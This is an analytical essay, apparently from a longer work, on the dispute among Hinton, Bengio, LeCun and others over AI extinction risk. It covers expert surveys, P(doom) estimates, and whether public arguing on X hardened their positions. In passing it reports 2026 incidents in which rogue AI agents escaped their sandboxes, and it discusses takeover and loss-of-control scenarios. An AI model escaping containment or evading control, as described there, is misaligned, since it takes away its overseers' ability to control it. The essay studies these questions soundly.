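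Bengio replied point by point, writing that the issue was prudence, not whether anyone "believed" in a particular scenario. He said that nobody had given him a credible argument that people would be safe with powerful AI that did not share their goals, and that nobody knew how to design AI that did. He also worried that even if a safe design existed, some people might deliberately give AI systems a drive for self-preservation. He mentioned Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who seemed to want humans to welcome AI successors.

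Bengio agreed that people had the power to make AI safe, but he said the world was investing 50 to 100 times more in making AI capable than in safety and governance. He had supported open source all his adult life, but he compared releasing very powerful systems to letting everyone own a machine gun. Jason Eisner, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft, supported the comparison. Bengio replied that restricting access would reduce the harm, though never to zero.

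LeCun told Bengio that researchers should design AI to be safe instead of imagining catastrophes. He rejected the comparison with weapons because AI is meant to enhance human intelligence, and he said a great deal of money was already going into making AI safe and reliable. He and Bengio may both have been right about the money. Broadly defined, safety research includes work to stop chatbots from giving wrong answers, which companies have commercial reasons to fund. Bengio was concerned with controlling systems more capable than people, and much less money went into that.

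### Bengio's argument from uncertainty

Bengio gave a short version of his case on 2 November 2023. LeCun was claiming that extinction was not a problem, "but he doesn't know — nobody knows", Bengio said in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). Together with his Facebook comments, this gives an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI may reach human-level abilities within a few years to a few decades.
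2. Nobody knows how to make such AI safe, and nobody has strong evidence that it could not cause a catastrophe.
3. The catastrophe could be enormous and permanent.
4. If people cannot rule out a loss of that size, they should take precautions against it.
5. So governments and companies should invest far more in safety and restrict access to the most powerful systems.

Bengio said that LeCun agreed with him about the timing. The weakest part of the argument is then the premise about precautions, because it seems to justify fearing almost anything. For example, nobody has strong evidence that radio signals from Earth will not attract hostile aliens, and the loss would be just as permanent, but few people think governments should spend billions on radio silence.

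To avoid this result, Bengio needs a positive reason to think the probability is more than negligible, and a lack of proof of safety is not one. He had such reasons, including the argument from instrumental convergence, but his case then depends largely on them, and LeCun disputed them.

How high the probability needs to be depends on the precaution. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that $100 billion of safety research would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth, whatever that chance is. If the chance is 5 percent, the research saves 40 million of the world's 8 billion people on average, at $2,500 each. If the chance is 0.01 percent, it saves 80,000 people at $1.25 million each, still far less than the roughly $13 million that American transport officials consider worth spending to prevent one death. If the chance is one in a billion, the research costs $125 billion per life and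 is a waste of money.

Even someone as optimistic as the expert who gave the 0.01 percent estimate should support a lot of safety research if it would work. Separately, LeCun doubted that it would, because he thought nobody could make human-level AI safe before there was a design for it. If he was right, the research could do almost no good even if the risk was high.

The argument from uncertainty and high stakes is less convincing as a case for restricting open models, because the restrictions might also cause a catastrophe. LeCun feared that a few companies would control everyone's information, and Bengio told Business Insider that concentration of power was "the number two problem". In a later essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio mentioned both the political power at stake and estimates that AI could be worth quadrillions of dollars.

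Other people used uncertainty as a reason not to worry. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a catalogue of sceptical arguments, cites Ng as holding that the future was too uncertain for anyone to consider such concerns usefully, and that researchers should work on clearer and more immediate problems. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that it can be possible to prepare for something that is hard to predict, and that safety methods might take longer to develop than the AI itself, so waiting could leave too little time.

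Ng had also compared fear of hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the response that people are already putting enormous resources into making AI more capable, so a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. This is a good reply to the claim that the problem is too distant to matter, but it doesn't show that any particular safety work done today will be useful.

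### Counting heads

A survey could test LeCun's claim about a silent majority, and a large one was running that month. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 researchers who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues. The survey closed on 24 October, five days before Tegmark and LeCun started arguing on X.

Grace and colleagues gave each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so the answers measure existential risk, not only extinction. Nearly all participants also estimated the chance that AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect if it could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey's example of such an effect was extinction.

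| Outcome | Median (mean) in 2022 | Median (mean) in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | not asked | 5% (14.4%) |
| The long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task is "extremely bad" | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) |

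Whether most researchers agreed with LeCun depends on what he meant by not believing in extinction scenarios. Most of the researchers thought extinction unlikely, and 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of those Grace and colleagues asked, 55 percent blamed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely on misunderstandings of AI research. These results support LeCun, but 58 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, and about 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5 percent chance of crashing, so it is hard to describe most of these researchers as unworried.

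Researchers' opinions about the danger barely changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came out in between. Their average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, even though they expected powerful AI much sooner. In 2022 they gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and in 2023 they gave the same chance by 2047.

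There is reason to be cautious about the exact numbers, because the answers to two of the questions were inconsistent. Researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI gave a median probability of 10 percent, twice the median for the question about AI causing those outcomes in any way. Losing control is only one of those ways, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Mentioning a specific cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

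Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when they saw the odds of other unlikely events before answering. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but the 5 percent figure is still not a measurement.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective.

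His refusal illustrates the bias that critics suspect in a survey with a 15 percent response rate. If half the respondents gave a figure of at least 5 percent, and no one who ignored the invitation would have, the share among everyone invited would be only 7.5 percent. Such a large gap is unlikely. Grace and colleagues described the topic vaguely in the invitation and offered $50, so many people must have decided whether to answer without knowing about the extinction questions. They also looked for signs of response bias and found none that would greatly change the results.

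People who attend an event because of its topic can give very different answers. For example, attendees at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent before it began, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers but avoided probabilities, which it thought hid the researchers' uncertainty. It concluded that most were not very concerned about an existential threat, according to Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The team complained that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views, as Tech Brew (2025) reported. Its results are compatible with a median estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction, because a researcher can give that estimate and still worry more about false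 information, which 86 percent of participants in the 2023 survey thought deserved substantial or extreme concern.

By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, 35 percent of those surveyed said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 38 percent said faster progress would. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but LeCun could no longer safely claim that a silent majority shared his view of policy.

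Some alarming expert estimates are about harms much smaller than extinction. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and a single hurricane can cause that much financial damage.

Open letters are a worse guide than surveys to what most researchers think, because they count only the people who agree. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to make the growing number of worried experts common knowledge. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It asked the American government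 to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. The letter shows that concern is common among people who build these systems, but not that most of their colleagues share it.

Agreement also counts for less when people get their opinions from the same sources. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the broadest of the extinction questions. Their median answer was 10 percent, and nine out of ten models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than among human researchers. The models learned from much of the same text, so their answers are not 241 separate confirmations. Researchers who all read Hinton's interviews, or all work with LeCun's former students, are not fully independent either.

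### Who is an expert on the danger?

Hinton called the other experts "equally qualified", but skill at building AI may not make someone good at predicting how it will affect the world. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on LessWrong, mentions a friend of its author who doubted the danger until he heard Hinton's warnings in May 2023. The essay credits Hinton, Bengio and LeCun with decades of experience and backing neural networks when most of the field preferred symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit symbols and rules.

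But the essay suggests that the three men may have been right partly by luck. They liked neural networks because they resemble the brain, while the networks probably work well for other reasons. A reader objected that the brain was worth copying because it is so capable. The essay also points out that the three men, like almost everyone, failed to foresee the rapid progress of the preceding few years. It concludes that their views deserve more weight than most people's, but much less than a physicist's views on the power of an atomic bomb. This seems about right, but it doesn't help in choosing between Hinton and LeCun, whose records are similar.

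Grace and colleagues say that the people they surveyed are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2116. The two questions describe almost the same event, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

Knowledge of safety research might be a better qualification. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about this research were also the least worried. But people who are already worried are more likely to study the subject, so this does not show that learning about safety makes people more worried.

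Yudkowsky and Soares treat the disagreement among experts as a bad sign. They write that nearly all the Manhattan Project scientists would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war risked catastrophe, whereas the three winners of the Turing Award for deep learning are split two to one on the risk from AI. Such a split would be reassuring in most fields, because people cannot build a bomb they do not understand, but AI companies can make their systems more powerful without understanding how they work. They admit that this does not prove their view, and they tell readers to judge the arguments instead of counting experts.

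Another disagreement in the Manhattan Project more closely resembles the dispute over AI. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others settled the matter with a calculation that other physicists could check, rather than by averaging their opinions. They found that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it.

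Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI, partly because the case for danger combines claims from several fields. Hinton and LeCun are unusually well qualified to judge whether a neural network can plan, but they have no special knowledge of whether a company would abandon a profitable product that its engineers thought unsafe. A historian of the tobacco industry may be better qualified to judge that.

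## Did the participants' positions harden?

In the autumn of 2026, LeCun and Hinton still disagreed about AI extinction risk roughly as much as they had in 2023. Years of arguing may have made them stubborn, or neither man may have encountered any evidence or argument that should have changed his mind.

### What would count as entrenchment

Entrenchment means that people become less responsive to argument or evidence about a view because they have been arguing for it. To show that this happened to a researcher, one would need evidence that should have shifted their view by their own earlier standards, a weaker response than they would once have given, and some reason to think the arguing caused the difference.

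Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and says in advance that a certain kind of accident is four times as likely if the danger is real. When the accident happens, her odds should rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or about 31 percent. If she only goes up to 15 percent, she has made about a third of the adjustment in log odds. That might just be caution. It would be entrenchment if the same accident would have led her to make most of the adjustment before she started defending her 10 percent in public.

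Holding the same view for years does not show that someone's position hardened, because they may have weighed each new fact fairly and found it weak. If their starting probability was tiny, even a large adjustment may not change what they say in public. Someone who starts at 0.01 percent and sees evidence that is fifty times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not should move to about 0.5 percent, and can still say "below 1 percent".

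The gap between two camps can widen because people change their minds in response to new information. If one camp's estimate of extinction risk stays at 1 percent while the other learns something and goes from 10 to 20 percent, the gap grows from 9 points to 19. Measuring that change requires dated estimates of the same outcome from both camps. A harsher tone is easier to document, since it shows in what people call each other, but people can lose patience with an opponent without becoming more certain of their own view.

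### What they said, and when

The table gives dated statements about the danger, with probabilities where the participants offered them. The entries for 2026 cover only the three prizewinners.

| | Before ChatGPT | 2023 | By the end of 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 2019: AI will seek to dominate only if people give it the motive | June: a grave threat is "preposterously ridiculous". December: P(doom) below 1% | October 2024: fear of dangerously powerful AI is "complete B.S." December 2025: expects a renaissance | October: not worried "at all" about extinction |
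| Hinton | 2015: human-level AI no sooner than 2070 | March: general-purpose AI in perhaps 20 years or less. Later: about 10% | 2024: 10–20%, with a personal estimate above 50%. October 2025: supports a conditional ban on superintelligence | September: about 10%. October: 10–20% |
| Bengio | Human-level AI is decades or even centuries away | About 20% | October 2025: supports a conditional ban on superintelligence | October: asks for international containment standards |
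| Ng | 2015: like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | June: cannot see how AI could cause extinction. October: the fear is exaggerated | 2024: opposes SB 1047 | — |
| Tegmark | 2017: hopeful about advanced AI if safety research keeps up | March: organises the pause letter | 2025: a race to human-level AI has a more than 90% chance of ending in loss of control | — |
| Yudkowsky | April 2022: expects humanity to fail at alignment | March: expects superintelligence built under present conditions to kill everyone | September 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | — |

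These figures are hard to compare. PauseAI, a campaign group that lists such estimates, warns that people often leave out the time horizon. Its list gives LeCun's P(doom) as "less likely than an asteroid". The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that an asteroid or comet had about a one in a million chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, so "below 1 percent" could overstate LeCun's estimate by a factor of ten thousand.

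In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gave LeCun's answer as "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". All these answers are upper limits, so his real estimate could have changed a lot below them without anyone noticing. Hinton doesn't much trust such numbers either. Axios quotes him as saying that people who offer them are "just giving you their gut feeling".

A P(doom) estimate also combines a judgement about machines with a judgement about governments. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, another part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares object that one person may give a high number because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. A change in someone's number might therefore reflect only a change in how hopeful they are about politics. Yudkowsky and Soares also correct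 Hinton, who is on their side of the argument but had exaggerated Yudkowsky's confidence by putting it at 99.999 percent, a level they call "insane".

The October 2026 headline of Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, published by *El País*, quotes Hinton as putting the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 1 percent. This is more likely to be an error, or a figure for some narrower event, than a sudden change of mind. Six weeks earlier, he had told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it would be silly to say 1 percent and that 10 percent was not an unreasonable estimate, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Eight days before the headline appeared, *The Guardian* published an interview in which he defended his usual range of 10 to 20 percent.

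### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton became alarmed in early 2023, but he had never been confident that people could control machines smarter than themselves. In 2015 *The New Yorker* reported him saying there was no good record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. When people asked why he carried on with his research anyway, Alpañés writes, he would quote Robert Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. He thought in 2015 that human-level AI was at least 55 years away, so his later change of mind was largely about timing.

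Hinton's change of mind came out of his own research. In his last years at Google, he was looking for learning methods that could run on low-power, more brain-like hardware, but he could not get them to work as well as backpropagation in large networks. He had long assumed that artificial networks would improve as they became more like the brain. In early 2023 he began to suspect that digital networks already learned better than brains do. A thousand copies of a digital model can each train on different text, then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. People have to share what they know through language, which is far slower.

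Hinton told CBS about his shorter timeline in March 2023. LeCun and Yudkowsky argued on Twitter the following month, Hinton and Ng recorded a conversation about the risks in June, and Hinton's exchanges with LeCun and Ng on X came in the autumn. Since all of these came after the CBS interview, they cannot have caused Hinton's change of mind.

Bengio also changed his mind before the public arguments of 2023. He signed the pause letter in March, and in an October article quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that his "apprehension steadily grew" as ChatGPT and similar systems improved. In July he told the US Senate that he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take a few years or a couple of decades. By then he put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20 percent. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reports that he had been asking people to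 convince him not to worry, because he would be "so much happier".

Bengio already knew the case for danger, having argued about Russell's coffee robot with Russell and LeCun on Facebook in 2019, but he did not become a campaigner then. In August 2023, after he had changed his mind, he wrote on his blog that researchers want to feel good about their work, and he thought this had helped keep him from taking the danger seriously earlier. The Facebook argument may still have given him a reason for alarm that became pressing only when ChatGPT appeared, and the dates alone cannot rule this out.

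None of the six changed sides because of the 2023 exchanges. Ng and Hinton came closest to agreeing, in a June conversation after Ng had asked worried people to explain their concerns. The two agreed that AI scientists should try to reach a consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had done. Four months later, Ng still called the fear of extinction exaggerated.

### Smaller changes after 2023

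Hinton's estimate of the extinction risk has been fairly stable, but the period it covers may have shrunk. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he first put the risk at about 10 percent in 2023 and raised it a year later. In December 2024 his estimate was 10 to 20 percent within thirty years. If the risk were the same every year, that would be 0.35 to 0.74 percent a year.

On *Newsnight* in September 2026, Hinton responded to a claim by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within ten years. Hinton said he had once expected the danger to arrive in 30 to 50 years and later in 10 to 20, but now thought it could be ten or less. If his own 10 percent estimate also covered ten years, it implies a risk of about 1.05 percent a year, which is 1.4 to 3 times his earlier rate. His estimate of the yearly risk may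 therefore have risen considerably, even though his overall figure barely changed.

His views on what to do have changed too. He did not sign the pause letter in 2023, but in October 2025 he signed the Statement on Superintelligence, whose conditional ban is a far bigger demand than a six-month pause. Signing it doesn't show that he and Bengio had stopped listening, because broad scientific agreement on safety would still satisfy them, even if that condition would be very hard to meet.

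Hinton does not want to halt AI altogether. In an October 2026 interview, summarised in 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said that AI would not stop and was too useful in science, medicine and education for people to refuse it. He wanted developers to prove that a powerful system was safe before releasing it, as drug companies do. Briefing American senators had made him slightly more optimistic about politics, though he noted that those who came were already the more worried ones. A week later, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set standards for containing models that can hack, according to Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026).

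These proposals are closer to LeCun's acceptance of product regulation than to Yudkowsky's demand that nobody build superintelligence. In August 2025 Hinton also moved towards LeCun's view of how to make AI safe, suggesting that it be given a maternal instinct. Bengio, who had told LeCun in 2023 that nobody knew how to design safe AI, founded a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to work on a possible design. He also chaired the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found, as Axios notes, that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Since he put his name to that finding, he was probably still open to reassuring evidence.

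Yudkowsky's view of the technology has hardly changed during this dispute. His main change of mind came long before it. Around the age of 20 he wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible, but he turned against the idea in the early 2000s. In an April 2022 essay he proposed that people should aim to "die with dignity", because he thought humanity was very unlikely to survive. In September 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to persuade the public and governments to stop the race. The title is as uncompromising as anything he posted in 2023, but if anything he became a little less resigned, since writing a book like this makes sense only if readers might still prevent the disaster.

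LeCun changed his mind about how soon human-level AI might arrive, or at least changed how he described it. In December 2023 he joked that it was always 10 to 20 years away. In September 2024 Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" off. TechSpot's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls AI apocalypse fears "complete B.S."* contrasted this forecast with LeCun's view that language models were not as smart as a house cat. But LeCun replied on X that he and Altman did not really disagree, because he had said that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade.

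LeCun and Hinton grew closer on timing but stayed far apart on extinction risk. LeCun had been calm partly because he expected a new AI design to take a long time, yet he did not become more worried as the expected wait shortened. This is only weak evidence of entrenchment, because he also expected guardrails to make the new design safe.

### Why LeCun still isn't worried

In October 2026 LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Her headline also applies the phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the interview he was talking about the rogue agents when he said it. Forlini describes him as the only one of the three prizewinners who was not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

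His reasons had changed little since June 2023, when, according to Taylor, he told reporters that the idea of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines". He also still blamed those giving the warnings for distressing the young, as he had in his argument with Yudkowsky. In May 2026 he said that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction, Fortune (2026) reported.

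His tone towards some people became harsher. In October 2023 he said that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but mistaken. By October 2026 he was calling Amodei "crazy" and effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk, "super toxic". He thought its followers in AI laboratories suffered from "paranoia". But his position was already firm in June 2023, when he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

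Many people attributed LeCun's optimism to his employer, Meta. PC Gamer added to its 2024 headline about his "complete B.S." remark that this was the attitude to expect from a company "with so much skin in the AI game". LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and a year later he was no more worried. Hinton's case doesn't fit a simple employer explanation well either, since he began to voice his fears before he left Google. However, LeCun now runs his own AI company, so his unchanged view is evidence that he wasn't just defending Meta, but it doesn't rule out an interest in public confidence in AI.

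Yann LeCun's position owes more to technical convictions he already held than to the arguments on Twitter. He argued in a 2019 article that AI would not want to dominate, and in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, he published a long paper that set out most of his design for a system with a world model and built-in objectives. These convictions also help explain his calm about language models, since he thinks the whole approach is a dead end.

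Public commitment may have made it harder for LeCun to reconsider. After three years of calling the idea of AI extinction risk preposterous and the people who believe it deluded, he would look foolish if he adopted it. Yudkowsky would face the same problem if he became optimistic after putting "everyone dies" on the cover of a book. LeCun and Yudkowsky argued online far more than Hinton did and changed their conclusions less. Arguing may have entrenched their views, or people with firm convictions may simply argue more, and six people are far too few to distinguish between these explanations.

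Hinton is a partial counterexample, since he turned against the technology that made his reputation, and Alpañés reports that he now partly regrets his life's work. Unchanged views were also common among researchers who took no part in the public argument. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023. Individual researchers could have moved in opposite directions without changing the median, and some did change their estimates. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his P(doom) had risen from about 20 percent to over 80 percent in two years.

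The incidents involving rogue AI agents in 2026 are the closest thing to a test of whether positions hardened, because LeCun and Hinton both commented on them. Each interpreted them in line with what he already believed. Constantin reports Hinton saying that people had dismissed such things as science fiction a few years before, "and it's all happened". LeCun blamed the incidents on bad sandboxes.

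Two researchers can reasonably respond differently to the same event. Suppose LeCun thinks the probability that AI agents would escape is 90 percent if the danger of a takeover is real and, because laboratories are careless, 80 percent even if it is not. An escape would then be only 1.125 times as likely if the danger is real, so it should hardly affect his view. If Hinton agrees with the first figure but puts the second at 20 percent, an escape would be 4.5 times as likely if the danger is real, and he should become considerably more worried.

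LeCun seems to have decided that the laboratories were careless only after the incidents. In 2019 he wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build powerful machines without safeguards. Suppose he would then have given leading laboratories only a 10 percent chance of letting their agents escape if there was no danger of a takeover. By that standard, the incidents were nine times as likely if the danger was real, and he should have noticeably raised his estimate of the danger. Changing the 10 percent to 80 percent afterwards is a way to avoid doing so.

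Even so, a ninefold increase would take him from 0.01 percent to about 0.09 percent, and he could still truthfully say he was not worried. His response to the incidents looks somewhat like entrenchment, but his lack of worry does not prove it. Nobody recorded what he would have said about such an escape before he spent three years arguing in public, so it isn't possible to tell whether the arguing affected his response.

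Hinton's position is also hard to test. Nvidia's Jensen Huang complained in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. According to Constantin, Hinton answered that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. That fairly describes a 10 percent estimate, but it also means that ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against him.

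### Friendship and disagreement

The dispute among the four old friends was at its harshest in one week at the end of October 2023, when they also showed their friendship publicly. Hinton accused Ng of promoting a conspiracy theory, and LeCun told Hinton and Bengio that they were helping companies that wanted to ban open research. VentureBeat reports that, around the same time, Ng posted a photograph of himself at a party for Hinton's retirement from Google. LeCun posted one of himself with Hinton and Bengio.

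These public gestures are weak evidence of how the men felt in private. But their friendships were much older than the dispute. LeCun had worked under Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s and with Bengio at Bell Labs a few years later, and in 2015 the three wrote a well-known review of deep learning. In November 2025 they appeared on stage in London with Huang, after sharing the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering.

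The participants' beliefs and personal relations seem to have changed independently. In 2022 LeCun and Hinton were defending deep learning against the same critics. A year later Hinton had changed his mind and they disagreed about whether it might end humanity, but they remained on good terms. LeCun reserved his rudest language for people outside this circle. He called Amodei deluded for a fear that Hinton and Bengio shared, so his tone seems to have depended at least as much on who the person was and whether he suspected a commercial motive as on what the person believed.

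Their friendship also makes it less likely that hostility alone explains their disagreement. They had known one another for more than thirty years and could talk whenever they liked without an audience to impress, but they did not come to agree about extinction risk.

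## Was the short, combative format to blame?

Private conversation had not settled the dispute either, so arguing on X cannot be the only reason for the deadlock. The format may still have made things worse, through short posts that leave no room for premises, audiences that reward attacks, ranking algorithms that spread those attacks, or the embarrassment of retreating in public. Researchers have studied all of these, but mostly among political partisans who do not know one another, whereas the participants in this dispute were specialists and several were old friends.

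### Too little room for premises

LeCun's argument that people can design AI not to take over has five premises. A fifty-word post on X that gave each premise ten words would have no room for evidence.

In November 2017 Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters. The communication researchers Kokil Jaidka, Alvin Zhou and Yphtach Lelkes used the change as a natural experiment, analysing 358,242 replies to American politicians from before and after it. Replies became more polite, less uncivil and more constructive, but also less empathetic and less respectful. This is decent evidence that a very tight limit makes arguments worse, but the study didn't test whether anyone changed their mind. Strangers replying to politicians also have less reason to be careful than Bengio had when he replied to LeCun.

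Longer replies seem to persuade better when people want to hear the other side. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion with their reasons and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. Chenhao Tan and colleagues analysed more than 20,000 of these discussions in 2016 and found that longer replies were more likely to earn a delta. Some back-and-forth helped, but after five rounds with the same person, a challenger had almost no chance of success.

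Ng came closest to using social media this way when he invited replies to *Existential Risk?*, though months of conversations with worried people did not persuade him.

Length limits on posts were not always what kept researchers from explaining their premises. LeCun's long reply to Tegmark in October 2023 had room for his premises about AI design, but he devoted much of it to lobbying and open models.

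People also leave out premises when they have hours to talk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments about AI's risks and effects from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of very long interviews. The typical argument had five premises, but 76 percent of the conclusions depended on at least one premise the speaker never stated. Speakers left unstated about a third of their causal claims and about two fifths of their definitions and value judgements, perhaps because they thought these were obvious. More time is evidently not enough to get people to state all their premises, and someone may have to ask for the missing ones.

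A tight length limit could also disadvantage whichever side has the longer argument. On the podcast, pessimists used 5.85 premises on average and optimists 5.47, so the disadvantage to pessimists would be small.

An exchange also doesn't have to be long to change someone's mind. In a 2024 experiment, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to explain their reasons to a language model, which responded to those reasons in three rounds of text. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the method works even when people think they are talking to a human.

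This suggests that answering a person's actual reasons matters more than length. But conspiracy theorists are often wrong about facts that a well-informed opponent can correct on the spot, whereas LeCun and Hinton know much the same facts about neural networks, and nobody can cite a document that settles whether guardrails will hold on a superintelligence.

### An audience that rewards attacks

In a 2021 paper, Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden measured how strongly audiences reward hostility by analyzing 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word that referred to the opposing political side raised the odds that people would share a post by 67 percent.

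Users seem to learn from such rewards. William Brady and colleagues analyzed 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users and found that those who got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage later expressed more of it. When a user's outrage got twice the usual number of likes and shares, they expressed only 2 or 3 percent more outrage the next day. That could add up for someone who posts daily for years, as LeCun did, but Brady and colleagues did not study scientists.

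These findings probably apply better to the spectators than to the experts. "Doomer" divides readers into camps much as a party name does, and a famous researcher's posts attract likes as a politician's do. But researchers also care what their colleagues think of them, and colleagues may prefer a careful argument. Likes also cannot explain why LeCun was so much ruder to Amodei than to Bengio on the same platform. Comparing the likes on his harsh and mild posts about extinction would test this more directly, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

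### Ranking and exposure to opponents

X's ranking could make this worse by showing attacks to more people. In February 2023 Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the ranked feeds of about 800 Twitter users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. Of the political posts in the ranked feeds, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feeds, and 46 percent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38 percent. The users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose for them to those in the chronological feeds.

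Later experiments tested whether the ranking of posts changes people's attitudes. During the 2024 American election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 volunteers install a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for ten days. The extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down the feed for some volunteers and up for others. Feelings towards the opposing party became about 2 points warmer on a 100-point scale in the first group and about 2 points colder in the second.

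In a study published in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on some political questions, though their feelings about the parties did not measurably change. People who switched to the chronological feed did not become less conservative. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led them to follow new accounts, which they kept following after they switched.

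So ranking can influence opinions, and turning it off may not undo the influence. But these effects were modest and concerned politics, and a 2-point change in warmth would do little to reduce a disagreement like the one between LeCun and Hinton. Ranking also affects the participants less than their audience, because X notifies users when someone replies to them, so Hinton could find out what LeCun had written to him without the ranking algorithm.

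Seeing more of an opponent's posts may not correct false impressions. In a study published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account that reposted 24 messages a day from politicians and commentators on the opposing side. After a month, Republicans who followed the liberal account had become noticeably more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account had become slightly more liberal, but that change could have been due to chance.

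Simply being exposed to opponents can therefore backfire. But those messages were mostly written to please the other side's supporters, and the participants had no relationship with the writers, whereas LeCun and Bengio were old friends.

### The cost of retreating in public

In the classic experiment on commitment, from 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to judge which line matched another in length, after the students had heard several other people give the same wrong answer. Those who had written down their own answer beforehand gave in to the group much less often than those who had not.

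Commitment makes people less willing to change their position, and a famous scientist with years of posts behind him has far more to lose than a student with a sheet of paper. But in this experiment, the students who held firm were right. Commitment protected them from a mistaken group, which is roughly how LeCun would describe his own refusal to defer to other experts. A format that made it easier to retreat could also make people more likely to give in to pressure.

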